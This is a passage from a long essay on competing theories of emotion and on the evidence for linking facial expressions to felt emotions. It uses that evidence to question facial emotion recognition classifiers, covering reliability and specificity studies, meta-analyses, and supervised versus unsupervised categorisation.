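On this account, an emotion is a combination of components. In Russell's example, Alice meets a bear in the woods, yells, freezes and runs. Her core affect changes, she attributes the change to the bear, she judges the danger, she acts, and her face and body change. In the traditional view, a single state called fear causes all of this, whereas Russell argues that each component has its own causes. Alice or a witness then notices that the combination resembles a familiar script and calls it fear.

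Alice has other fears. She squashes a spider that she knows is harmless, speeds to the airport for fear of missing a flight, and buys bonds when she fears a fall in share prices. Russell asks what these cases have in common, apart from the word "fear", that distinguishes them from things that aren't fear. He compares emotion words to constellations. The stars in the Big Dipper are real, but the grouping depends on where the observer stands, and astronomers no longer use it to explain anything. In the interview, he quotes Izard, who defends emotions as natural kinds, agreeing in 2010 that the term "emotion" might also stop being used to explain anything.

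Russell's later theory is a harder objection to the classifier than his circular model of emotion. He denies that any facial signal is unique to a single emotion, and if he is right, better scales will not help a system find such a signal.

### Barrett's theory of constructed emotion

Lisa Feldman Barrett, who made the main objection to the 27 categories, started with a view close to Russell's. Barrett and Bliss-Moreau (2009) described affect as a property of the mind that psychology cannot break down further. In her theory at the time, people turned affect into anger or fear by applying a concept to it. She has since dropped that step. Barrett and Lida, in *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields*, treat valence and arousal as summaries that the brain computes while it makes sense of a situation, rather than as the raw materials of emotion. The older version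 still appears in accounts for engineers. *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding*, for instance, describes constructed emotion as an extension of Russell's two dimensions.

In the current theory, the brain receives signals from the body but not their causes, so it must work out what they mean. A racing heart, for example, may come from fear, coffee or climbing stairs. The brain must also run the body on limited energy. Barrett and Lida argue that it does both by predicting. It reassembles parts of past situations that resemble the present one, and these parts contain plans for the heart, breathing and muscles, along with the sensations that should follow. Signals from the body and the surroundings favour one plan over the others. When they contradict the prediction, the brain can learn by correcting it. If the past situations are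 ones the person has learned to group as anger, the result is an instance of anger.

In this theory, preparing to act produces the experience of emotion. In the usual account, which Ekman shares, an event triggers an emotion, which then changes facial expression and heart activity.

People learn the grouping from those around them, largely through words, which help because the members of an emotion category need not look or feel alike. Barrett and Lida give the example of a dandelion, which is food in a salad, a weed in a lawn and a flower in a bouquet. Its category depends on what someone wants to do with it, not on its appearance. Instances of anger likewise share a purpose, such as removing an obstacle or punishing someone, though that purpose can differ between occasions.

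Barrett therefore treats "anger" as the name of a population, as biologists have treated species since Darwin. The variation among its members is real, and the average member is an abstraction. For example, the average American household in 2020 had 2.53 people, a size no actual household can have. Barrett and Lida say that the typical angry face is also an abstraction, as are the brain patterns that researchers extract for each emotion by pooling many people's scans.

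Basic emotion theorists accept variation too, but they disagree with Barrett about how much cases vary and why. Keltner treats a display that departs from an emotion's prototype as a less typical case of the same emotion. Barrett holds that the best example of an emotion differs with each situation, and that the fear of a bee sting and the fear of rejection by a lover have no shared core.

She and Lida cite evidence from rodents in support. A rat that can move about avoids the place where a threat might be, and a confined rat freezes. When the threat is certain and there is no escape, rats kick bedding at it or jump on it and bite. Researchers have called all these behaviours fear, but different brain circuits support them.

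Barrett and Lida ask how much the theory of types can accommodate before it should be rejected. The same question applies to their own theory, since few findings would contradict a theory that expects variation everywhere. They say that asking what makes all cases of fear fear has no meaning from their point of view, which will satisfy few people who don't already agree. But their theory does make a testable prediction. If people reliably made the same face in the same emotion, whatever the situation and wherever they grew up, that would be strong evidence against it.

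### One angry person on three occasions

Suppose a manager takes credit for an employee's work in front of the whole department. The employee gets angry about it three times in two days, and each time an office camera or her phone films her face.

In the meeting she keeps still. Her brain draws on earlier occasions when someone powerful wronged her in public and speaking up made matters worse, so her body prepares to hold her face and hands steady and wait. She knows she is angry, but a classifier with six emotion categories plus neutral would probably label her "neutral".

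That evening she tells her brother about it on a video call. She can speak freely, and she wants him on her side. She scowls and raises her voice, and the classifier returns "angry".

The next morning she passes the manager in the corridor and smiles at him. She has seen a smile unsettle people who expected a scene, and she wants him to wonder what she will do. Barrett and Lida use a smile meant to intimidate as an example of this. The classifier returns "happy". She may even be enjoying herself, as Barrett and Lida accept that anger can be pleasant.

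Ekman could explain two of these cases without giving up his theory. He held that people learn rules about when to show an emotion, so she may have suppressed a scowl in the meeting and covered one with a smile in the corridor. On his account, the scowl expresses anger and the other two faces conceal it. Barrett would count all three as equally expressions of anger, because each is what the anger consisted of on that occasion. A recording of the face alone won't show which of them is right, and on either account the classifier is right in one of the three cases.

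### What an engineer would have to change

The dimensional objection is the easier one to address. An engineer replaces the softmax over seven classes with two outputs, v̂ for valence and â for arousal. Annotators rate each face on the two scales instead of choosing a word, and training penalises the squared distance between the network's outputs and their ratings, (v − v̂)² + (a − â)². The camera, the images and most of the network can stay the same. The system can then distinguish irritation from rage by degree and give drowsiness its own position. Systems of this kind already exist. Fear and anger remain hard to tell apart, and the outputs still measure perceived emotion unless the people in the images supply the ratings.

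Changing the scale would not make the model any more accurate about the employee in the corridor. If she was not enjoying herself, rating her smile as pleasant and moderately activated is as wrong as labeling it "happy".

The reason lies in what the network estimates. Even if every training label recorded what the person really felt, a system that receives only a face f can learn no more than the probability of an emotion e averaged over contexts c:

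$$p(e \mid f) = \sum_c p(e \mid f, c)\, p(c \mid f)$$

Suppose that 80 percent of the smiling faces in the training images come from parties, where 95 percent of smilers are happy, and 20 percent come from disputes, where 30 percent are. The best estimate from a smile alone is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3, or an 82 percent chance that the person is happy. At a complaints desk, where every customer is in a dispute, the system will still give 82 percent when the correct figure is 30. These numbers are invented, but any face-only system has this problem if the meaning of an expression depends on the situation. This includes systems that give a valence score, because the score is an average over the same contexts.

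On Barrett's view, an emotion recognition system would also need information about what has just happened, what the person is trying to do and how the same person has behaved before. More body sensors would not be enough, because she expects heart rate and skin conductance to vary within an emotion as much as faces do. *Exploring effects of response biases in affect induction procedures* points out that, on this theory, nobody can consistently identify an emotion from such signals, least of all from one alone, so a person's own report should come first. Relying on self-reports would mean collecting them from the same people in many situations, which costs far more than having crowd workers label faces.

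A face can still be useful evidence. Barrett and Lida write that a smile has *some* probability of expressing anger, given similar situations in the past. That probability can be low. If angry people in a particular setting nearly always scowl, a face-only system might do well there, but how often they scowl has to be measured.

### Faces as social signals, and emotions as judgements

Alan Fridlund, who took part in the 2015 debate with Keltner and Cordaro, has a different objection. He thinks people use their faces mainly to influence one another. A smile invites friendly contact, a scowl warns someone to back off, and a sad face asks for help. Any of these may accompany the matching feeling, but he doesn't think their purpose is to express it. In an experiment he published in 1991, people watched a pleasant film in different social conditions. They smiled more when a friend watched with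 them than when they were alone, and nearly as much when they only believed the friend was watching the same film in another room. Their reported happiness did not follow the same pattern.

An obvious objection to Fridlund's theory is that people also smile when they are alone. He answers that they often have someone in mind, as the viewers did. This is plausible, but it weakens the theory by making it hard to disprove, because a critic can rarely show that a solitary person was imagining no one. For software, his view suggests labels for intentions rather than emotions, such as "wants to approach" or "wants to be left alone". The Beijing office door that opens for a grin already fits his view, because employees grin in order to get in.

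Appraisal theorists distinguish emotions by how a person judges an event. Judging that someone else caused a harm, and that one might still put it right, goes with anger, while judging that a threat is beyond one's control goes with fear. In some versions the judgement causes the emotion, and each emotion has its own pattern of judgements. These versions come close to basic emotion theory, and *Investigating Emotion Perception via the Two-Dimensional Affect and Feeling Space* notes that both posit separate categories and an outside trigger. In other versions, including Barrett's, an appraisal only describes how the situation seems to the person. *Integration of Two Skeptical Emotion Theories* (Moors, 2017) combines a dimensional form of appraisal theory with Russell's account of construction. Appraisal theorists also specify fairly precisely which part of the context matters. To tell the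 motorist's fear from her anger, a system would need to know whether she thought she could still do anything about the other car.

### An attempt at reconciliation

Basic emotion theory and constructed emotion theory may explain different things. Van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2025) argue this in *Basic emotions or constructed emotions*, using four questions that the biologist Niko Tinbergen asked of any behaviour: how it works, how it develops, what use it is and how it evolved. They conclude that basic emotion theorists mostly ask how emotions evolved, while Barrett asks how feelings arise. Van Heijst and colleagues define an emotion as a bodily response to an outside event that helps an animal survive, and a feeling as the mental representation of that response. In the angry employee, the pounding heart would belong to the emotion and "I'm furious with him" to the feeling.

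Their proposal leaves room for both innate reactions and learned emotion concepts. As evidence of innate reactions, they cite an experiment in which people saw a happy or angry face for 30 milliseconds, followed by a neutral face. The participants did not notice the first face, but their own facial muscles still made matching movements. Human infants also make faces at sweet and bitter tastes that resemble those of 11 other primate species.

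The support is uneven across the standard list of emotions, though. According to *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions*, fearful faces overlap considerably in humans and great apes, and human smiling and laughter probably have ape counterparts, but researchers have so far found no clear ape faces for anger, surprise or sadness.

The evidence on learned concepts also has gaps. Barrett makes detailed claims about how children acquire emotion categories, but Van Heijst and colleagues knew of no study that had tested her theory on infants. In one experiment, American adults learned three emotion categories that have names in Japan, Thailand or Germany but not in the United States. Feedback that included the names did not help them, which fits poorly with a theory that gives words a central part in learning.

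In *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025) rejected this settlement, which divides emotion into objective bodily states and subjective feelings. They argued that the division rests on three misleading simplifications and misrepresents their theory. They called the two theories "intrinsically irreconcilable" because the theories start from incompatible assumptions and require different methods of evaluation. Barrett's chapter with Lida helps explain the objection. If the brain prepares the heart and gives the event its meaning in one process, there is no finished bodily emotion for a feeling to represent.

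Van Heijst, Ploeger and Kret (2025) answered with *Beyond Right and Wrong* in the journal's November 2025 issue. They declined to argue over who was right, saying that such arguments keep researchers in separate camps, and repeated that the theories could complement each other. They accepted part of Barrett's warning against reading human emotion categories into chimpanzee behaviour, but didn't address the main point of her reply, that the theories' assumptions clash.

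This disagreement is partly about what the word "emotion" should mean, but evidence from the body shows that it is also about facts. Studies have found no single pattern of heart rate, sweating and similar responses for anger as a whole, but they have found patterns for narrower kinds, such as anger in self-defence. A basic emotion theorist can conclude that the narrower kinds are the innate ones and that the everyday word lumps them together, much as Scarantino and Griffiths argued. Barrett can conclude that bodies prepare differently for different situations, as she predicted. To decide between them, researchers would have to test whether the narrower patterns stay the same in people who have learned different emotion concepts.

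Van Heijst and colleagues agree with Barrett that a smile can go with many feelings besides happiness, but think it may have a specific function in a specific context. For example, across primate species, including humans, drawing back the lips and the corners of the mouth seems to appease an opponent in aggressive encounters. A researcher could test this by filming quarrels and recording what the other party does after the smile, without deciding what anyone felt. The test needs footage of both parties, which a system that sees one cropped face does not have.

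## Whether felt emotions produce the expected faces

Under every theory in this dispute, an angry person may smile. Ekman explains the smile by display rules, Keltner by variation around a prototype, and Barrett by the variety of anger itself. They disagree about how often such mismatches happen. Researchers can measure this by provoking an emotion, filming the face, and checking whether the person makes the expression that the theory assigns to the emotion. They should also check how often people make the same expression when they feel something else, though most researchers don't.

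### Reliability and specificity

Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed the evidence for the six classic emotions. They call a facial expression *reliable* if people usually make it when they feel the emotion, and *specific* if they don't also make it in other states. Most people with influenza have a fever, so fever is a reliable sign of influenza, but many other infections cause it too, so it isn't specific. For a scowl and anger, the two quantities are

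$$\text{reliability} = p(\text{scowl} \mid \text{anger}), \qquad \text{specificity} = 1 - p(\text{scowl} \mid \text{no anger})$$

People who are not angry also scowl, for example when they are confused, concentrating or suffering from indigestion, and each of these scowls lowers the specificity of scowling as a sign of anger.

Barrett and her co-authors graded the evidence using thresholds from a 1999 paper by Jonathan Haidt and Dacher Keltner, so the standard comes partly from a leading basic emotion theorist. Rates of 70 to 90 percent count as strong evidence, 40 to 70 percent as moderate, 20 to 40 percent as weak, and below 20 percent as no support.

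They also require that a finding generalise to other people, cultures and settings, and that there be independent evidence that the person really was in the emotional state. Hardly any study meets the second requirement. Most researchers ask people what they feel, or assume that a stimulus, such as a film of a spider, evokes the same emotion in everyone.

### What the 2019 review found

For adults filmed during real emotions, Barrett and colleagues relied mainly on a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, which covered 76 studies and 4,487 people. On average, people made the expected face in 22 percent of emotional episodes, with averages for individual emotions ranging from 11 to 35 percent. The correlation between the strength of the expression and the measure of emotion averaged .31 and ranged from .06 to .45. In an earlier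 version of the analysis, the expected face appeared more often than chance for every emotion except fear.

In The Times' *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019), Barrett gave a figure of about 25 percent for how often anger produces the expected face. For happiness, the review describes two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. The researchers looked for the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the corners of the mouth and is reputed to be the sign of genuine happiness. In the first study 8 of 55 winners (15 percent) produced one, and in the second 25 of 119 (21 percent) did. All eight smiles in the first study came while the fighter was interacting with someone. Whether fighters were engaging with the audience predicted the smile better than how happy they reported being.

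The judo results fit Fridlund's view that people smile to communicate with others rather than because they are happy. A basic emotion theorist could answer that a champion feels triumph, which has its own display, so the researchers looked for the wrong expression. That answer would defend the theory, but a seven-class system still couldn't label the champion's emotion correctly because it has no class for triumph.

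Display rules are the usual explanation for missing expressions, and researchers can test it with babies, who can't yet mask what they feel. In a 1983 experiment, researchers gave seven-month-olds a cookie and then took it away. The babies scowled, which the researchers took as anger. Years later, members of the same team decided that the scowl went with distress in general. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* describes a later experiment with 72 eleven-month-olds in three countries, in which an adult held the baby's arms still or showed it a growling toy gorilla. The researchers found no clear link between the emotion they meant to provoke and any particular face. This is only modest evidence against display rules as the whole explanation, because babies can't say what they feel and the researchers had to infer the emotion from the situation.

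Specificity is harder to report because few researchers have measured it. Most published studies record how often angry people scowl, but not how often people who aren't angry do. The available evidence isn't encouraging. People can produce a Duchenne smile at will, and often use one to show submission or friendliness. Quickly raising the eyebrows uses two of the action units in the standard faces for surprise and fear, but in various parts of the world it is also a greeting, a thank-you, an invitation to flirt, or a "yes".

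The grades that Barrett and colleagues gave to the main kinds of evidence are as follows.

| Whose faces | Reliability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in developed countries, real emotions, laboratory | Weak | Unknown |
| Adults in developed countries, real emotions, everyday settings | Weak | Unknown |
| Adults in developed countries, posing | Weak to strong | Unknown |
| Adults in small, remote societies, real emotions | Unknown | Unknown |
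| Adults in small, remote societies, posing | Weak to strong | Unknown |
| Babies and toddlers | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| People blind from birth | Unsupported to weak | Unsupported |

The fourth row matters most for the claim that the expressions are universal. It is empty because Barrett and colleagues found no studies that had measured how people in such societies move their faces during real emotions. The New Guinea experiments tested how villagers judged photographs and how they posed expressions.

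"Emotional Expressions Reconsidered" (Barrett et al., 2019) concludes that the expected faces are neither reliable nor specific enough to justify inferring what someone feels. Faces are still somewhat informative, since people scowl in anger more often than chance would predict. That makes a scowl one expression of anger, but the paper found no grounds for treating it as the defining one.

### Posed faces and felt ones

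People's faces match the expected ones much better when they pose an emotion than when they feel it, but the emotions that match best are different. In two studies, students in seven countries posed the faces they believed they made. The evidence that these matched the expected faces was moderate to strong for anger, fear and surprise, and weak for disgust and sadness. When people feel the emotion, the match is best for disgust and worst for surprise, and fear may not produce its expected face at all. People apparently share a clear idea of what a frightened face looks like without making that face when they are frightened.

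One reason posed and spontaneous expressions might differ is that two partly separate nerve pathways control the face, one for deliberate movements and one for spontaneous ones, as Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) explain in *Faking It Isn’t Making It*. Damage to one pathway can leave a patient able to smile on request but not at a pleasant event, and damage to the other has the reverse effect. Lee, Hwang and Kim (2026), in *From seeing to showing*, describe a classic experiment in which the psychologist Carney Landis provoked people with music, smells and electric shocks, then asked them to pose emotions without feeling any. The poses looked more like the typical expressions than the real reactions did.

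Even professional actors pose less uniform faces when they are given a specific situation. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios instead of single emotion words. Of 13 emotion categories, only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately reliable and specific faces. A network trained on posed collections such as JAFFE or CK+ therefore learns faces that people make more consistently in a studio than in daily life.

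### The argument over the 2021 meta-analyses

*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) presents three new meta-analyses of the six emotions. The first counted only complete expressions, coded with FACS, and found an average co-occurrence of emotion and expression of .13. For anger, one widely used definition of the complete expression requires lowered brows, raised upper eyelids, tightened lower lids and tightened lips together. The second also accepted other coding systems and partial expressions, such as lowered brows alone, and the average rose to .23. If these are read as proportions, like the 22 percent in the earlier analysis, people made the complete face about one time in eight and at least part of it less than one time in four.

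In the third analysis, the strength of people's reported emotion correlated with the strength of their expressions at .30 on average. Across the analyses, the link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. Results also varied between samples by more than chance would explain, which suggests that the link depends on the participants or the procedure. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions "do not reliably co-occur with their predicted facial signal".

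Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) reached the opposite conclusion in a comment titled *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*. Tracy is among the psychologists who revised basic emotion theory. The three accepted the figures but disputed their meaning. They calculated that the association is up to 50 percent larger than a typical effect in social psychology, and larger than 76 percent of the effects that earlier meta-analyses had found in social and personality psychology.

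They also argued that the true figure is higher, because Durán and Fernández-Dols had left studies of "amusement" out of the main analysis of happiness and had excluded designs that compare the same person at different moments.

The second exclusion matters more. Some people have lively faces and others hardly move theirs, whatever they feel. When a study compares one person's face with another's, this difference hides part of the link between feeling and expression. Comparing each person with themselves removes this problem. *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions* did this with tennis players during competitive matches. The correlation between how strongly a player felt an emotion and how strongly they showed it was .58 for positive emotion after won points and .64 for negative emotion after lost ones, about twice the figure in the meta-analysis.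 Each extra step of positive feeling roughly doubled the odds of a visible positive expression, whether the players rated the expressions themselves or two coders had to agree on them. But the study distinguished only positive from negative emotion. Furious and miserable players both count as showing negative emotion, so the high correlation doesn't mean that anger has its own facial expression.

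The comparison with other effects in social psychology is less persuasive, because most of those effects describe tendencies in groups and nobody proposes to use them to read individuals. Durán and Fernández-Dols can accept the ranking and keep their conclusion, because they were testing whether an emotion produces a signal that a science of emotion could be built on. Much of the disagreement is about the meaning of "reliably". Witkower, Rule and Tracy are right that the association appears consistently across studies, but Durán and Fernández-Dols use the word to mean that the face usually accompanies the feeling, which it doesn't.

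### A real association that cannot classify one person

What a correlation of .30 means for one person is easy to work out. Rank people by how strongly they feel an emotion and again by how strongly they show it. If both quantities follow the usual bell-shaped distribution, the chance that a person falls in the same half of both rankings is

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

If feeling and face were uncorrelated, someone who guessed from the face whether a person's feeling was above or below the median would be right 50 percent of the time, the same as tossing a coin. With a correlation of r = .30, they would be right 60 percent of the time. That advantage is easy to detect across thousands of people but is almost no use for judging any one of them.

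Measurement error makes the observed correlation weaker than the true one. Trained FACS coders agree with each other at about .80 on individual action units, and people are imperfect judges of their own feelings. If self-reports have a reliability of .70, which is a guess, the true correlation would be .30 divided by the square root of .80 × .70, or about .40. That raises the six in ten only to 63 percent, and an emotion recognition system adds its own measurement errors. Even the tennis players' correlation of .58 gives only about 70 percent, and only for someone who already knows the player's usual range.

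The largest recent study shows the same contrast between groups and individuals. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) showed people the 2,185 short videos from the study of 27 categories, made 45,231 webcam recordings of their reactions and asked what they felt. The researchers used the average expression of everyone who watched a video to predict the average feeling. Predicted and reported feelings correlated at .70 in the United States and .80 in Japan. Single reactions predicted feelings only modestly. One person's expression accounted for 14.5 percent of the variance in the average expression for a video among American viewers, and 3.1 percent among Japanese viewers.

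A film studio could use this method to learn that a scene makes audiences sad, but not whether a particular viewer is sad. Both figures also come from favourable conditions, because the researchers told participants to use their faces expressively after people in a pilot study said they had been holding back. Several of the researchers work at Cowen's company, Hume AI, although the finding about individuals does little to help the company.

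Dawel and colleagues describe the association between feelings and faces as above chance but "weak and variable", and cite the comment by Witkower, Rule and Tracy among the evidence. This fairly describes what the two sides agree on. The probability that a person making a particular face has a particular feeling also depends on how common the feeling is.

### The body as a check

These studies all depend on people's reports of what they feel. If each emotion had its own pattern of heart rate, breathing and sweating, researchers could check the face against the body without self-report. Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, looked for such patterns in 202 laboratory studies of healthy adults. They contrasted two hypotheses. On the "fingerprint" hypothesis, cases of anger vary somewhat but share a bodily pattern that identifies them as anger.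 Barrett, one of the paper's two senior authors, favors the "population" hypothesis, on which the bodily patterns in cases of anger differ widely and overlap with those in cases of fear.

Emotion clearly affects the body, and average responses rose for 59.4 percent of the measures. But the pattern of increases did not clearly separate one emotion from another, even when the researchers used a classification program to search for combinations of measures. Anger, for example, may raise a person's skin conductance, lower it or leave it unchanged. For 54 percent of the effects, sampling error could not account for a moderate to substantial part of the variation between studies. The method of provoking the emotion, such as films or imagined scenes, explained little of that variation.

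Some defenders of the fingerprint hypothesis say that laboratory emotions are too weak to bring out the full pattern. Siegel and colleagues can't rule this out, since all their studies took place in laboratories. Until someone finds the pattern elsewhere, researchers can't tell from bodily measurements whether a person is angry or afraid, so they still have to ask.

### Recordings from 2025 and 2026

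Newer studies mostly use software to score the face. In *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences*, people on video calls spoke in turn under conditions meant to make them angry, joyful or sad. Their self-reported emotions differed between conditions as intended, but their measured facial anger and sadness did not, and they showed as much facial joy in the anger condition as in the joy condition. In the driving simulator study *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), many passengers reported strong discomfort while their faces showed no detectable reaction, and a few smiled. Skin conductance tracked the discomfort better.

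Such results could mean that the faces did not move or that the software missed small movements, and researchers can't always tell which from the studies. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, filmed 148 Korean adults during joyful, frightening, sad and neutral clips, and report in their title that face and feeling diverged. But their software measures summarized positive and negative expression, so they are better evidence about valence than about whether anxious people make the fear face.

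*FRAME VR* (2026) studied viewers watching films in virtual reality. A headset with face-tracking sensors recorded 5,314 expressions, and viewers reported what they felt after each clip. A program that used only the viewer's point in the film identified the emotion better than one that used facial movements. The viewers had instructions to hide their feelings, which makes emotions harder to read from the face, just as Cowen's instructions made them easier to read. People at work or in a waiting room get neither instruction, so their expressions probably fall somewhere in between. Still, if the film's timeline identifies the emotion better than the face does, a system that uses only the face lacks the more useful information.

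### A study that could decide

Lee and colleagues found 49 neuroscience studies in which people produced facial expressions. The expressions arose from felt emotions in only 10 of them. In the rest, people imitated or posed faces, or researchers stimulated the expressions directly. A decisive study would need the same people to feel many different emotions.

Testing six emotions in three social settings, with five episodes of each combination, would take 90 episodes per person. That is a lot, but Cowen's Japanese participants each watched 274 videos on average. The settings should include being alone, with a friend and with a superior, because in an early experiment on display rules, Japanese students hid their distress with smiles only when a high-status experimenter was in the room. The study should also include states other than the six emotions, such as concentration, confusion and physical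 effort, which are needed to calculate how often a scowl means something other than anger.

To test this, researchers have to evoke emotions strong enough to show on the face. Pain researchers adjust the heat of a probe to each volunteer's threshold, and Lee and colleagues recommend similar tailoring for emotion, such as asking people to recall their own saddest memory and then checking what they felt. *Saliency-guided Emotion Modeling* (2025), which also found facial expressions and self-reports in conflict, proposes that people rate their feelings continuously during a film, because a single rating at the end may describe a different moment from the one on camera. The ratings should cover every emotion on a scale, so that a person can report being angry and amused at once. Rating might itself change people's expressions, so a second group should watch without rating.

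In a good test, researchers would not tell participants to show or hide their feelings. Coders who don't know which emotion the researchers intended would record facial action units and compare them with each person's resting face. The researchers would fix the expected faces in advance and publish a full table of how often each expression occurred with each emotion, including false positives. The Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* describes recording voice and body movements along with the face, which would also test the revised theory's claim that much of the signal lies outside the face.

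The theories predict different results. If Ekman is right, people who feel a strong emotion while alone should usually make the expected face, and the exceptions should occur mostly when someone is watching. Fridlund would expect the face to depend more on the audience than on the feeling. Barrett would expect it to vary with what the person is trying to do, even when they are alone and report the same emotion. The results could also differ by emotion, with a reliable face for disgust and none for surprise. That would count against all three theories, but a developer could use it to decide which of the seven classes to drop.

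## Whether categories are found in the data or supplied by the labels

Developers defend the seven classes by pointing out that a network trained on labelled faces can correctly label new faces far more often than guessing would. They argue that if anger and sadness were not real groupings, the network would have had nothing to learn. Psychologists have made the same argument from brain scans and heart rates. Critics reply that a network learns whatever division the labels impose, so its accuracy can't show that the division existed beforehand.

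Nearly every system described so far uses *supervised learning*, meaning that it learns from labelled examples. Suppose someone labels thousands of animal photographs "farm" or "zoo". A network trained on them would sort new photographs almost perfectly, because cows, pigs and chickens look different from lions, giraffes and penguins. But a chicken is more closely related to a penguin than to a cow, so the network's accuracy would not show that farm animals are a natural group. The same network would do about as well if it were trained on the same photographs labelled "bird" or "mammal".

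High accuracy on new photographs shows that the labels go with some difference in the data, since a network trained on labels assigned by coin toss would do no better than chance. It doesn't show whether that difference is the one the labels name, or whether another list of categories would have worked equally well. *What's Real?* (Barrett and Theriault, 2025) gives the example of engineers who build programs that detect scowls and describe them as detecting anger.

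### Forced choice

Psychologists faced this problem with human judges long before they had neural networks. In 1994 James Russell, who devised the circumplex, published a critical review of cross-cultural studies of facial expression. He objected to forced choice, to preselected photographs of posed expressions, and to designs in which each judge saw all the expressions and could compare them. He argued that the support for universal recognition weakened when researchers changed these features. He thought that faces and emotion words are probably linked, but loosely, and perhaps differently from one culture to another.

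A fixed list can produce agreement by itself. If a judge can tell only that an angry face looks unpleasant, she can pick at random from the four of Ekman's six words that name unpleasant emotions. She will be right 25 percent of the time, against 17 percent for picking from all six, so she will beat chance without recognising anger. The list can also determine the answer. In an earlier experiment, Russell showed judges a standard "anger" photograph with different sets of words, and they called it contempt, disgust or frustration depending on which words he offered.

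Ekman replied in the same journal, calling the critique "mistaken" in his title. He accused Russell of misrepresenting what universality means and omitting findings that contradicted him, and he presented new data that he said refuted the forced-choice objection. Izard argued instead that Russell's criticisms concerned only whether people everywhere attach the same words to facial expressions, not whether they make the same expressions. That distinction is fair, but it is a better defense of the theory than of the software, because a classifier trained on crowd workers' labels depends on the words.

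Researchers can avoid the list of labels by asking people to sort faces. In 2014, Maria Gendron, Barrett and their colleagues gave photographs of posed faces to Himba people in north-western Namibia, who had little exposure to Western culture, and asked them to make piles in which everyone felt the same emotion. Americans who did the task made piles that roughly followed the standard categories. The Himba participants put the smiling faces together, and most of the wide-eyed ones, but mixed many of the others. When asked to name the piles, they often named behaviour, such as laughing or looking, where Americans named feelings.

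Gendron's team then gave some participants emotion words to sort by. Both groups' piles moved closer to the expected ones, though clear differences between the cultures remained. Barrett takes this as evidence that emotion concepts help to produce the "universal" pattern. A basic emotion theorist can reply that the words made an odd task clearer. The results don't fit a strong version of either theory very well. Even without the words, the Himba recovered part of the standard division, chiefly the separation of smiles from everything else. *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding* notes that defenders of basic emotions have also found flaws and alternative interpretations in studies of this kind.

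### A pattern that no case matches

Even when a classifier succeeds, the pattern it learned for an emotion may not be a picture of that emotion. Clark-Polner, Johnson and Barrett argued that the brain patterns in Saarimäki and colleagues' 2016 study are statistical summaries. No single scan need match such a pattern, they argued, just as no household contains the average 2.53 people.

A small invented example shows how. Imagine six brain regions. In every episode of anger exactly one of the first three is active, each equally often, and in every episode of fear exactly one of the last three. Writing 1 for active and 0 for inactive, the average anger pattern is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0) and the average fear pattern is (0, 0, 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓). The classifier assigns each new episode to the nearer average. For an angry person whose first region is active, (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), the squared distances are

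$$d^2_{\text{anger}} = \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 + 2\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 = \tfrac{2}{3}, \qquad d^2_{\text{fear}} = 1 + 3\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 = \tfrac{4}{3}$$

This episode, like every other angry episode, is closer to the anger pattern, so the classifier is right 100 percent of the time. But that pattern is an average in which three regions are each slightly active, and it never occurs in anyone. Two angry people may have no active region in common. A researcher who published the average as an "anger network" would be describing three regions that had never all been active together.

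The example also gives defenders of categories an argument. Anger and fear do differ in these six regions, and a defender could say that the data contain three biologically distinct kinds of anger. Clark-Polner, Johnson and Barrett are right that accuracy can't establish a shared pattern, but one could still exist. Finding out requires looking at the individual episodes.

Barrett (2017), in *Pattern Classification Explained*, describes an imaginary phone app that sorts photographs into healthful food and dessert. The app labels a slice of apple pie "dessert" if the photograph is closer to its summary of desserts than to its summary of food, even if it resembles neither closely. If someone photographs a doorknob, the app still labels it "food" or "dessert", much as an emotion classifier must choose from its list. Barrett adds that different studies have produced different-looking summaries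 of the same emotion, even when their classifiers were accurate.

### The same data with and without labels

If the categories are in the data, a program should be able to find them without being told what they are. Methods that group data without labels are *unsupervised*, and Azari, Westlin and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain*, set them against supervised classifiers on three sets of data. Barrett was the senior author. The team mostly used a Gaussian mixture model, which treats each observation x as a draw from one of K bell-shaped clouds:

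$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

Here π_k is the share of observations that come from cloud k, μ_k is its centre and Σ_k describes its spread. Adding clouds always improves the fit, so the researchers chose the number of clouds with the lowest Bayesian information criterion, BIC = m ln n − 2 ln L, where m is the number of quantities the model has to estimate, n is the number of observations and L is the probability the fitted model gives to the data. Another cloud lowers the BIC only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty for its extra parameters.

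The brain data came from scans of 16 people as they immersed themselves in short spoken scenarios meant to evoke fear, happiness or sadness. Each emotion had 30 different scenarios, played twice, and some were deliberately untypical, such as unpleasant happiness. This is much more variety than usual. By the paper's count, one earlier study that reported brain patterns for nine emotions had used two stimuli for each. A neural network trained on five-sixths of a person's scans correctly classified the emotion in the remaining sixth 46 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. The mixture model found one cluster in eight of the 16 people, two in six and three in the other two. Where it found more than one, the clusters mixed trials from all three emotions and did not correspond to valence or arousal either.

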